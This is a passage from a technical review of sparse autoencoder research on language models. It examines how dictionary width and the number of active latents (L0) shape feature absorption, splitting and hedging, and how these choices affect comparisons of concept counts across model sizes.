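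| Absorption | "starts with S" | "starts with S" with gaps, "short" | The general latent is silent on text that fits its label |

### Why training for sparsity rewards these changes

Suppose "red" and "triangle" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for a red triangle contains 3 units of "red" and 4 of "triangle". Two separate latents reconstruct it exactly, with activations of 3 and 4. A single latent that points along this 3-to-4 combination also reconstructs it exactly, with an activation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$.

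All the common training methods favor the single latent. An L1 penalty falls from $7\lambda$ to $5\lambda$, and JumpReLU's penalty on the number of active latents falls from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$. TopK has no penalty, but the combined latent uses one of the $k$ places instead of two, so the other place can go to a latent for something else in the text, which lowers the reconstruction error.

Jin and colleagues prove a more general version that includes partial absorption. Say that a token contains $a$ units of a general concept and $b$ units of a specific one, and the specific latent takes over a share $\alpha$ of the general latent's work. The two activations then add up to

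$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \sqrt{(\alpha a)^2 + b^2}.$$

For $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, the sum falls from 7 with no absorption to about 5.8 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 5 at $\alpha = 1$. An L1 penalty therefore favors every increase in absorption, while TopK favors only complete absorption, because both latents stay active until $\alpha = 1$.

The proof assumes that reconstruction stays equally good when one latent replaces two. A latent has a fixed direction, so it can replace two latents exactly only if the two concepts always occur in the same proportion. When the proportion varies, combining them makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate, so the incentive to combine them is weaker.

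The width of the dictionary limits how many combinations of properties can have their own latents. If a model represents $p$ properties with $m$ possible values each, a dictionary needs $pm$ latents to list the values separately and $m^p$ to list every combination. Three properties with ten values each need 30 latents for the separate values or 1,000 for the combinations. A wide dictionary may have room for the combinations when a narrow one does not.

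Training can even favor a latent for a combination of concepts over a latent for a new concept, although the combination adds no information. Suppose a JumpReLU dictionary with $\lambda = 1$ has room for one more latent. A latent for a combination that occurs on 1 percent of tokens reduces the number of active latents by one each time, which lowers the average loss by 0.01. A latent for a new concept of squared length 4 lowers the error by 4 and adds 1 to the penalty each time it fires. If the concept occurs on 0.1 percent of tokens, the average loss falls by only 0.003.

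The LessWrong discussion *do sparse autoencoders find true features* calls the extreme case maximal feature splitting. It would take exponentially many latents, so real dictionaries stay well short of it. The discussion also suggests that too much splitting may be better than too little, because researchers can still trace how a model uses a concept when a dictionary has split it across several latents. That seems reasonable for tracing computations, but it doesn't help with counting concepts, since each of those latents adds to the count.

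### Measuring how much of a wider dictionary is new

Leask and colleagues developed *SAE stitching* to separate new information from repetition. They trained eight dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304, or from 1 to 128 times the model's hidden size. All eight used the same sparsity penalty and 300 million training tokens, and their L0s were between 35 and 44.

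The basic test adds one latent from a wide dictionary to a narrow one and measures the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent has supplied information the narrow dictionary lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a *novel latent*. If the error rises, the narrow dictionary already had the information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so they call the latent a *reconstruction latent*.

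Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so they classify latents by direction. A latent from the wide dictionary counts as novel if its cosine similarity to every latent in the narrow dictionary is below 0.7. Bussmann and Leask give the full counts for adding latents from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent one:

| Class by direction | Lowers the error | Raises the error | Total |
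|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 | 879 |

By these counts, 43 percent of the wide dictionary's latents are novel, though Bussmann and Leask's summary gives about 35 percent. Leask and colleagues found that only about 6 percent of latents fall below the cutoff when the dictionaries have equal width, so variation between training runs does not explain most of the novel latents.

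The classification agrees with the error test for 80 percent of latents. Of the novel latents, 96 percent lower the error, but so do about a third of the reconstruction latents. The reconstruction latents may do this because Bussmann and Leask trained with an L1 penalty, which makes activations too small. A redundant latent can then lower the error by making up for the shortfall, without adding new information.

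Adding all 657 novel latents to the narrow dictionary lowers its error by almost 10 percent. The wide dictionary's error is 18 percent lower than the narrow dictionary's original error, so the novel latents account for about half of the improvement. To replace the remaining latents, Leask and colleagues link similar latents across the two dictionaries and swap each linked group as a whole. The swaps usually lower L0, because the wide dictionary uses fewer active latents to represent similar information. Some wide latents link to several narrow ones, as expected if wide latents can combine narrow ones.

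The cutoff of 0.7 doesn't carry over to other models. Leask and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope dictionaries with widths of 16K and 32K, and found that latents tended to lower the error only if their similarity was below about 0.4. With a cutoff of 0.7, many redundant Gemma latents would have counted as novel. Comparing the share of novel latents in two models therefore requires finding the right cutoff for each.

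Bussmann and Leask also built dictionaries by collecting novel latents from one width after another and retraining their directions. One with 40,214 latents had a lower error than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304, which fits the idea that many latents in a wide dictionary mainly repeat information. But these dictionaries had many more latents active per input, which would lower the error anyway. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288.

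### Breaking latents into parts

Leask and colleagues looked for composition directly by training *meta-SAEs*, which are sparse autoencoders that take the directions of another dictionary as inputs instead of a model's activations. They trained one on the 49,152 directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries and gave it 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each direction.

The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check whether such breakdowns were informative, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options. The model was right 73 percent of the time on a sample of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

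The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from the ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. This is good evidence that a few directions from a narrow dictionary can approximate many directions in a wide one.

The meta-SAE result is weaker evidence that the wide latents contain nothing else, because the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in their directions. The other 45 percent may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Some components also look more like associations than parts. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities, but Californian cities aren't part of what Android is.

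### Is any width the right one?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no other set would do as well, nothing is missing and no unit breaks down further. Their narrow dictionaries are incomplete because wider ones contain novel latents, but the wide dictionaries aren't atomic because many of their latents break down into simpler ones. Since adding latents makes a dictionary more complete but also makes its latents more likely to be composites, they conclude that no single width gives canonical units.

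The paper recommends trying several widths and choosing whichever suits the task. Its tests of single latents as text classifiers support this, since the effect of width on accuracy varied across the eight datasets. The paper acknowledges that it studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

The same results can also be read in light of an earlier conjecture by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic that there is an ideal set of "true features", which a dictionary of unlimited width would find. A narrower dictionary would cover the same features with more general latents, so its exact width would matter less. On this view, the split latents are closer to the model's real concepts than the general latent they replace.

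The conjecture could also explain some of the meta-SAE results. Bricken and colleagues expect features to have similar directions if they lead the model to similar predictions. The directions for Einstein and for other scientists could then overlap even if the model treats Einstein as a separate concept. A meta-SAE works only from directions, so it can't distinguish shared parts from this kind of similarity.

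The two accounts differ on whether splitting eventually stops as dictionaries get wider. It should stop if there is a limited set of true features and a dictionary has found them all, but continue if training keeps producing combinations. A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's post proposed weekdays as a test: once a dictionary is wide enough to separate the seven days, wider ones should ideally still have seven latents for them. Until someone finds a width at which splitting stops, the number of latents is weak evidence of the number of concepts under either account.

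The training objective may also be to blame, more than width. Leask and colleagues' main experiments used a penalty that rewards composition, so their results don't rule out canonical units under another kind of training.

### Rarer latents in wider dictionaries

Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries at six widths, from $2^{14}$ (16K) to $2^{19}$ (512K), for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with the same sparsity coefficients at each width. These dictionaries let researchers follow latents through a larger range of widths in bigger models.

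Across 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, most latents in the 9B dictionaries with an L0 of about 50 fired less often as the width increased, although a small group of extremely frequent latents remained. At an L0 of 50, the average latent fires on 0.31 percent of tokens in the narrowest dictionary and 0.01 percent in the widest.

Because L0 is the same at both widths, the wide dictionary can't simply be the narrow one plus extra latents. The narrow dictionary already averages 50 active latents per token, so for new latents to fire as well, some of the old ones must have split, started to fire less often or disappeared.

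Wider dictionaries also had a lower delta loss at the same L0, but we can't infer from this how much of the extra width went to new concepts. A new concept lowers the loss by supplying missing information, but a composition can also lower it by freeing a place among the active latents for something else. The narrowest dictionary also had half as much training data as the others, which may explain some of the improvement from the first increase in width.

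### Labels fit less well as width increases

A latent's *sensitivity* is the probability that it fires on text similar to the text that normally activates it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) estimated this without first describing the latent in words. For each latent, they collected 15 passages that activate it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar ones. They used the share of new passages that activated the latent as the estimate.

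Among Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 at a width of 64K to 0.85 to 0.87 at 1M, so the share of similar passages that fail to activate a latent roughly doubled. At any one width, dictionaries with a higher L0 had slightly higher sensitivity. Sensitivity still declined with width after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often latents fire, and they also found the decline in seven types of dictionary trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M.

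Poorly written passages don't seem to be the cause. In a blind test, human raters judged 79 percent of the passages that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83 percent of the passages that did activate it.

A bigger concern is that Tian and colleagues excluded latents that were too rare to provide 15 examples or that often failed to fire on shortened passages. This removed 51 percent of the latents they sampled at 64K and 79 percent at 1M. The decline persisted when they changed the cutoff for shortened passages, but the results provide little evidence about the rare latents that make up much of a very wide dictionary.

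Low sensitivity also doesn't always mean that a latent is faulty. Anthropic's third base64 latent would probably score low on sensitivity, because a language model writing similar-looking strings might produce ones that don't decode to readable text. Human raters wouldn't notice the difference either. But the latent follows a consistent rule that nobody can see from a few examples.

Either way, ordinary labels become less accurate. In the 1M-wide dictionary that Tian and colleagues studied most closely, 1,347 latents scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, but 82 of these had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. A researcher who gives the larger model a wider dictionary should therefore expect its latents to fit their labels less well, regardless of the model.

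### Training that protects general latents

*Matryoshka* autoencoders, named after nested Russian dolls, train several widths inside one dictionary. Jin and colleagues tested a version with 65,536 latents in which the first 2,048, 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 latents must each reconstruct the activation on their own. The training loss adds up the errors of the nested dictionaries,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2,$$

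where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents.

Nesting increases the loss from absorption. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" is in a later group. If the activation for the word "short" contains 3 units of the general concept and 4 of the specific one, the first group's squared error is at least $4^2 = 16$. If the general latent does not fire, the error is $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$. Absorption therefore adds 9 to the loss for every nested dictionary that contains the general latent but not the specific one. Nesting adds no such penalty when both latents enter the dictionary in the same group.

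Jin and colleagues' method, *cross-sample consistency regularization* (C2R), adds a penalty for pairs of latents with similar directions. The penalty for each pair is the sum of the two latents' total activations, multiplied by the squared similarity of their directions. A latent's total activation is the square root of the sum of its squared activations over a batch of tokens.

Suppose 100 tokens start with S, and four of them are the word "short". The general "starts with S" concept has a strength of 1 on all 100 tokens, and "short" adds 1 unit in a perpendicular direction on the four.

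| | L1 penalty (λ = 1) | C2R totals | Squared similarity | C2R penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 104 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Full absorption | 101.7 | 12.6 | 0.5 | 6.3 |

Absorption lowers the L1 penalty but raises the C2R penalty. Most of this increase comes from the similarity, because a "short" latent that has absorbed the general concept must point partly in that concept's direction.

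Jin and colleagues compared the methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with $k = 100$, training each dictionary five times. OrtSAE, one of these methods, penalizes similar directions regardless of how active the latents are. The splitting score is the number of latents needed to detect a first letter.

| Method | Absorption rate | Average highest similarity to another latent | Splitting score |
|---|---|---|---|
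| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.333 | 1.10 ± 0.07 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.187 | 1.07 ± 0.04 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.104 | 1.06 ± 0.02 |
| C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 0.099 | 1.04 ± 0.02 |

Jin and colleagues write that C2R has the lowest absorption in these runs, but their figures show that Matryoshka does. Matryoshka cuts absorption by about four-fifths, but predictions become slightly less accurate when its reconstruction replaces the activation. C2R cuts absorption by about two-thirds without that loss of accuracy. The differences in splitting are too small to rank the methods. C2R's low similarity between latents is partly a result of its design, since its penalty acts directly on similarity.

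Neither method has removed the dependence on width. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls with width in Matryoshka dictionaries too. Jin and colleagues ran their main C2R experiments at a single width, so those experiments don't show whether C2R's latents stay the same when the dictionary grows. They also warn that C2R may suppress real distinctions between concepts with similar directions. In a comparison of model sizes, this could make the count of latents too low in whichever model has more closely related concepts.

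### Counting latents in small and large models

Suppose a small and a large model both represent three colors and three shapes. The small model's dictionary has six latents for them, one for each color and shape, while the large model's wider dictionary has nine, one for each combination. The large model would appear to have 50 percent more concepts, and labels such as "red triangle" would make them look more specialized. If an equally wide dictionary trained on the small model also produces the nine combinations, the difference came from the dictionaries.

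Matching latents by their labels can also cause errors. Both dictionaries may have a latent labeled "starts with S", but the one in the wider dictionary may not fire on "short" and "small". A researcher who sees it fire on fewer tokens could wrongly conclude that the large model has a narrower concept. Testing both latents on a full list of words that start with S would reveal the gaps. Narrow dictionaries can also distort labels by mixing correlated concepts in one latent (feature hedging).

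Using the same settings for both models doesn't guarantee their latents are comparable, because absorption also depends on the subject model. Jin and colleagues trained BatchTopK dictionaries with $k = 100$ at layer 20 of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, which have the same hidden size. The absorption rate was 0.007 in Qwen and 0.147 in Llama, about 20 times as high. Each figure comes from one layer and apparently one training run, but a gap that large between two models of about the same size means researchers should measure absorption separately in every model they compare.

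## How the number of active latents changes what is learned

A dictionary's directions depend on L0 as well as on width. Training with a lower L0 adjusts every direction to the new limit, rather than only turning off the weakest latents on each token. Two dictionaries of equal width can contain quite different latents if one has an L0 of 50 and the other has an L0 of 200. If a large model has more concepts active on a typical token than a small one, training both models' dictionaries with an L0 of 50 could distort the large model's latents more.

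### Two views of L0

Most researchers treat L0 as a free choice. They train dictionaries at several L0s, plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the training method with the lowest curve. The LessWrong post *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* states that this comparison assumes the dictionary with the lower error at a given L0 is better. The comparison also assumes that any reasonably small L0 is as valid as any other, so the choice depends only on how much accuracy a researcher will give up for sparsity.

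Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, argue that both assumptions are false. They think a model has some average number of concepts active per token, its *true L0*, and that a dictionary trained at any other L0 will have latents that mix concepts. The two assumptions would allow two models to share an L0 for convenience, but if Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, a shared L0 must be wrong for at least one of the models when their true L0s differ.

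### Why a low L0 produces mixed latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest example has two concepts, represented by perpendicular directions of length 1. The first concept is present alone on 40 percent of inputs, both are present on another 40 percent, and neither is present on the rest. The true L0 is 1.2, but the dictionary is limited to one latent per input. The table compares Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's two dictionaries with a third that follows from the same numbers.

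| Latents | Error, first concept alone | Error, both concepts | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First concept; second concept | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Mix of 0.6 first and 0.4 second; second concept | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| First concept; equal mix of both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true dictionary has the highest error because it can reconstruct only one concept when both are present. A latent that points partway toward the second concept therefore lowers the average error. The third dictionary has no error because one of its latents represents the pair, as the "red triangle" latent did.

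Their general argument covers any number of concepts. Suppose that concepts $i$ and $j$ each have a strength of 1 when present, and that training adds a small amount $\varepsilon$ of concept $j$ to the latent for concept $i$. If both concepts are present but the limit on L0 keeps $j$'s own latent inactive, the squared error falls by about $2\varepsilon$. If only $i$ is present, the error rises by about $\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these changes are about 0.20 and 0.01. A little mixing therefore lowers the average error even if the limit keeps $j$'s latent inactive only occasionally, so training moves away from the true dictionary even when it starts there.

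They confirmed this with five concepts, each present on 40 percent of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. At an L0 of 2, the dictionary learned all five concepts exactly. They then started a dictionary at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. BatchTopK allows this because it fixes only the average number of active latents. When the first concept was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four came to include some of the first concept, and when the correlation was negative, they included a negative amount of it.

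Negative mixing could be a serious problem in language models, since most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter. Amplifying that latent to steer the model would also push it away from Harry Potter, in a direction that may not correspond to any concept.

The proof doesn't fully explain these experiments. It assumes a dictionary without bias terms, in which case training always favors adding a positive amount of the omitted concept. In the experiments, the sign of the added amount matched the sign of the correlation, and uncorrelated concepts didn't mix at all. The bias is a likely reason for the difference, because it can supply the average amount of an omitted concept. The latents then correct only for departures from that average, which depend on correlation.

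Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this mixing as a form of *feature hedging*. Chanin and coauthors had earlier described hedging in dictionaries with too few latents, where a latent also includes parts of correlated concepts that have no latent of their own. Hedging arises because it reduces the reconstruction error, whereas absorption arises because it reduces the number of active latents.

The effect is large in a bigger toy model with 50 correlated concepts in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, also limited to five active latents, had an error of 4.88. The trained dictionary would look much better on a plot of error against L0, even though low L0 had corrupted every one of its latents. This is good evidence against using such plots to judge whether latents are correct, at least when L0 is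 too low.

### What happens when L0 is too high

When too many latents can be active, many dictionaries besides the true one reconstruct well. Suppose two concepts point along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Latents that point along $(5,-1)$ and $(-1,5)$ can reconstruct either concept exactly if both may be active at once. If only one concept is present and only one latent may be active, only the true directions reconstruct it exactly. An unnecessarily high L0 therefore removes the pressure on the autoencoder to learn the true directions.

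In the 50-concept model, a dictionary with an L0 of 18 still learned many concepts correctly but mixed others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed L0 during training. A dictionary that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the right concepts, while one that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones. They suspect that low-L0 solutions are local minima, which training has trouble leaving. A researcher who has to guess L0 seems safer guessing too high, though the evidence comes from a model whose true L0 was only 11.

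### Estimating the right L0

Nobody can look up the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the dictionary's own directions. Their measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents,

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(w_i, w_j)|,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. If many latents contain part of the same concept, they become more similar to each other. For instance, two otherwise perpendicular latents that each contain a component of 0.3 along a third concept have a similarity of $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. In the 50-concept model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

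For real models, they trained BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 latents at a range of L0s, each on 500 million tokens. They compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with results on over 100 *sparse probing* tasks, which test how well a classifier can detect a labeled concept from only a few latents.

- In Llama-3.2-1B, at layer 7, $c_{\text{dec}}$ had a clear minimum. It began to rise sharply once L0 dropped below about 200, and probing was best near that point.
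- In Gemma 2 2B, at layer 5, the same sharp rise began at about 200 and probing was again best there. But above 200 the curve was nearly flat, and its lowest point was somewhere in the flat part.
- At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with a billion training tokens, the minimum was around 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend looking for the bend where similarity starts to jump, because the bend matched the probing results better than the lowest point did. They conclude that L0 is too low in most public dictionaries, since L0s under 100 are very common on Neuronpedia, even for large models. By this standard, every L0 target in Gemma Scope 2 and both values of $k$ in Qwen-Scope would be too low for a model like Gemma 2 2B.

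The level of $c_{\text{dec}}$ isn't comparable across models, because even random directions have an average absolute similarity of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, which is 0.035 at a hidden size of 512 and 0.012 at 4,096. A researcher therefore has to train a series of dictionaries for each model to find its bend. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked very well in toy models but took a lot of tuning in language models.

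JumpReLU may offer another clue. In the 50-concept model, a wide range of sparsity coefficients led to an L0 close to 11. If language models behaved the same way, a researcher could look for an L0 that barely changes as the coefficient varies. Training toward a chosen L0, as McDougall and colleagues did for Gemma Scope 2, would hide any such tendency.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe problems with two other methods for choosing L0. One, based on how compactly a dictionary describes the activations, can compare only dictionaries that reconstruct the activations about equally well, so it can't choose an L0 for a given width. The other adds latents on each input until the reconstruction has about the same norm as the activation, which tends to give L0s much higher than most researchers consider practical.

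### Objections to a single correct value

The toy concepts are either absent or present with a strength close to 1. In a language model, a token might evoke a few concepts strongly and hundreds of others faintly. The true L0 would then depend on how strong a concept must be to count. It could be very high, and many of the active latents might contribute little to the reconstruction. Removing the weakest activations from a trained dictionary and measuring the damage would show how many of them matter.

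A related objection is that a model may have an almost unlimited number of ever rarer concepts, so no dictionary could hold them all. This mainly affects the choice of width, since only a limited number of concepts need be active on any one token. But it also affects L0, because a narrow dictionary can't represent every active concept. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the 50-concept model a dictionary with 25 latents, the best L0 fell from 11 to about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent concepts that were active at once. Even at that L0, the latents mixed some concepts because the dictionary was too narrow.

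The correct L0, if there is one, therefore depends on both the model and the dictionary width. Many of the width comparisons in the previous section held L0 fixed, which makes them harder to interpret. If wider dictionaries need a higher L0, the widest ones in those comparisons may have been the furthest below their correct L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the same L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. For Gemma 2 2B, they measured how strongly each latent's direction lined up with ordinary activations. Many latents seemed less mixed at an L0 of 750 than at 200, but others seemed more mixed. BatchTopK uses one threshold for all latents, whereas JumpReLU can adjust the threshold for each latent, which may be why JumpReLU did better on probing at high L0s.

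*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested several kinds of dictionary on a larger artificial model with 16,384 concepts, 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34. The concepts are correlated, and many belong to hierarchies. The dictionaries had only 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than there are concepts. L0 varied from 15 to 45, and no method recovered the concepts perfectly at any L0.

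Even in a model with a known true L0, the choice of L0 also involved a trade-off between precision (how often a concept is present when its latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the concept is present). This differs from the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction shown in the usual plots. Matryoshka dictionaries had the best latents despite relatively poor reconstruction.

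The case that a very low L0 corrupts latents is fairly strong, but the case that each model has one correct L0 is weaker. The evidence from real models covers only two small models and a few layers. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves say that $c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding the best one. Latents can also be similar because they represent related concepts, as with the three base64 latents, and the proof behind $c_{\text{dec}}$ excludes this possibility by assuming that concepts are perpendicular.

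### Fewer latents recur across seeds as k rises

If a high L0 leaves many dictionaries equally good, training runs with different random seeds should learn different latents. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK dictionaries with 8,192 latents on a billion tokens, using layer 3 of Pythia-70m, which has a hidden size of 512. For each $k$ they used three seeds and called a latent *stable* if both other dictionaries had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. A latent counted as live if it fired at least 100 times on 1.31 million test tokens.

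| k | k/d | Live latents | Stable latents | Average firing frequency of live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12.5% | 97.3% | 64.2% | 0.8% |
| 128 | 25% | 89.4% | 55.7% | 1.7% |
| 256 | 50% | 21.4% | 3.4% | 15% |

The last column is $k$ divided by the number of live latents. At $k = 256$, so few latents were live that each fired, on average, on about one token in seven.

Dead latents explain only part of the collapse. About 16 percent of live latents were stable at $k = 256$, still far below the rates at the other two settings. Lim and colleagues also tried a cutoff based on the similarity that random pairs of latents would reach at each $k$. This raised the match rate at $k = 256$ to between 12.6 and 15 percent, compared with 65.7 to 83.5 percent at the lower values of $k$. They cite earlier work by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues that also found less agreement at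 higher $k$.

All the runs saw the same data in the same order, which probably made their latents easier to match. A seed baseline that also varied the data order might be lower.

High stability does not show that 64 is the best of the three settings. Low-L0 latents can be wrong in the same way every time, because the correlations that cause hedging are in the data and don't change with the seed. High stability rules out the kind of failure in which training has many equally good solutions, but a stable latent may still mix several concepts.

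The same $k$ may also have a different effect in a larger model. At $k = 256$, the number of active latents is half the activation's dimension in Pythia-70m, but 6.25 percent of it in a model with a hidden size of 4,096. Under the earlier estimate of overlap between random directions, $\sqrt{k/d}$, the error in measuring one latent is 0.71 of the signal in Pythia-70m and 0.25 in the larger model. By that measure, $k = 256$ in the larger model corresponds to $k = 32$ in Pythia-70m, and the collapse seen in Pythia-70m at $k = 256$ would occur in the larger model at $k = 2{,}048$.

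Lim and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this inference, because they varied $k$ at only one hidden size. If the collapse happened because 256 exceeds the number of concepts a token evokes, and that number is similar in larger models, the collapse would occur near $k = 256$ in those models too. The collapse could also be mainly a training failure that better methods for reviving dead latents would fix.

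Lim and colleagues trained dictionaries on larger models, but only at $k = 64$. With the expansion factor held at 16, the stable share was 67.2 percent in Pythia-160m and 56.2 percent in Pythia-410m. The Pythia-410m dictionaries were trained on half as many tokens, and stability generally rises with training, so the lower figure can't be attributed to model size.

### Quality measures disagree about the best L0

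Another way to choose L0 is to test which value gives the most useful dictionary. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 dictionaries on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with L0s from about 20 to 1,000, and scored them on several tasks. The table gives the general trends for Gemma 2 2B, mainly from dictionaries with about 65,000 latents.

| Measure | What it tests | L0 with the best scores |
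|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can describe a latent and then predict which text activates it | Often low |
| Sparse probing | Whether single latents detect labeled concepts | Often moderate |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant trait, such as gender when predicting profession | Often moderate |
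| Loss recovered | How well the subject model still predicts text from the reconstruction | High |
| Absorption | Whether general latents fire everywhere they should | High |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, but leave others alone | High, above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting the latents for one class harms only that class's classifier | High, above 400 |

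Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. They were surprised that scores on the last two measures were best at such high values, and suspect that a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent. That fits the hedging argument. But the measures don't all peak near the true L0, as they should if hedging were the only problem.

The compromise is lower than the estimate of about 200 for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Part of the difference comes from giving weight to interpretability scores, which favor low L0s. The probing tests also differ, since Karvonen and colleagues focus on single latents, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report results with 16 latents per classifier at this layer. If a dictionary has split a concept across several latents, a 16-latent classifier can still detect it, but a single-latent test will give the dictionary a lower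 score.

Choosing the best-scoring L0 separately in each model can also mislead when the tasks use labeled concepts. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns on these tasks in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and they think the smaller model represents some of the concepts too weakly for the tasks to work as intended. A difference in the best L0 could then reflect which labeled concepts the smaller model represents well, rather than how many concepts are active in it.

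The scores are even harder to compare. In the post that accompanies the benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues warn that most of the measures are meant for comparing dictionaries on the same model. They trained dictionaries on Pythia-1B and on a version of it with random weights. The trained model's dictionaries generally scored much higher, except on targeted probe perturbation. That measure depends on changes in classifier accuracy, and the classifiers started from a much lower accuracy on the random model.

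### Three rules for setting L0 across model sizes

The rules differ mainly in what they assume about how many concepts a token evokes as models grow. To see how far apart they can be, suppose that 200 is right at Gemma 2 2B's hidden size of 2,304, and apply the first two rules to the Gemma 3 models:

| Subject model | d | Same k | k in proportion to d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 200 | 56 |
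| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 200 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2,560 | 200 | 222 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 200 | 467 |

Using the same $k$ for every model size is right if a token evokes about as many concepts in a large model as in a small one, which is plausible if the number depends mostly on the text. But a larger model might also represent more about the same text, such as its style or what it implies. In that case, a shared $k$ would cause more hedging in the larger model's dictionary, and its latents would look broader and less distinct. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the larger model has messier representations, when the dictionary just had too few active latents.

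A $k$ that suits a 4B model may be too large for the smallest model. A $k$ of 200 is 31 percent of the hidden size of Gemma 3 270M. In Pythia-70m, stability across random seeds collapsed when $k$ was somewhere between 25 and 50 percent of the hidden size. If stability depends on that percentage, a $k$ of 200 could leave the 270M model's latents largely dependent on the seed.

The ScopeSAE dictionaries scale $k$ in proportion to hidden size $d$. This keeps $\sqrt{k/d}$ constant, so active latents overlap about equally in every model. The rule is right if larger models use their extra dimensions to hold more active concepts at the same level of interference. If they instead keep the number of active concepts the same and use the extra dimensions to reduce interference, the rule gives the larger model too high an L0.

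The rule has some mathematical support as an upper limit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a result by Wu and Yu on when training can recover a true dictionary, at least from a starting point close to it. In that result, the limit on the number of active directions grows as $1/\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the largest similarity between any two directions. For a fixed number of random directions, $\mu^2$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/d$, so the limit rises roughly in proportion to $d$. This limit applies to how many active concepts a dictionary could recover, and a model may have far fewer.

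This rule works as poorly for mixture-of-experts models as a fixed expansion factor does, because it gives Qwen3-30B-A3B the same $k$ as the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

Estimating L0 separately for each model doesn't require assuming that the number of active concepts grows with model size or stays the same. It does assume that each model has a fairly definite true L0 and that the estimator works equally well in all of them. The flat curve at layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B casts doubt on the first assumption. The estimates at layer 12 ranged from 200 to 300 depending on the training method, so they may be imprecise, and a difference of that size between two models would mean very little.

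The estimated L0 also depends on width, so researchers must choose a width rule before estimating it. If the larger model gets a wider dictionary, its estimated L0 may rise just because the dictionary can represent more of the active concepts. If both models get the same width, the larger model's estimated L0 may be lower because its dictionary may omit more of the model's concepts.

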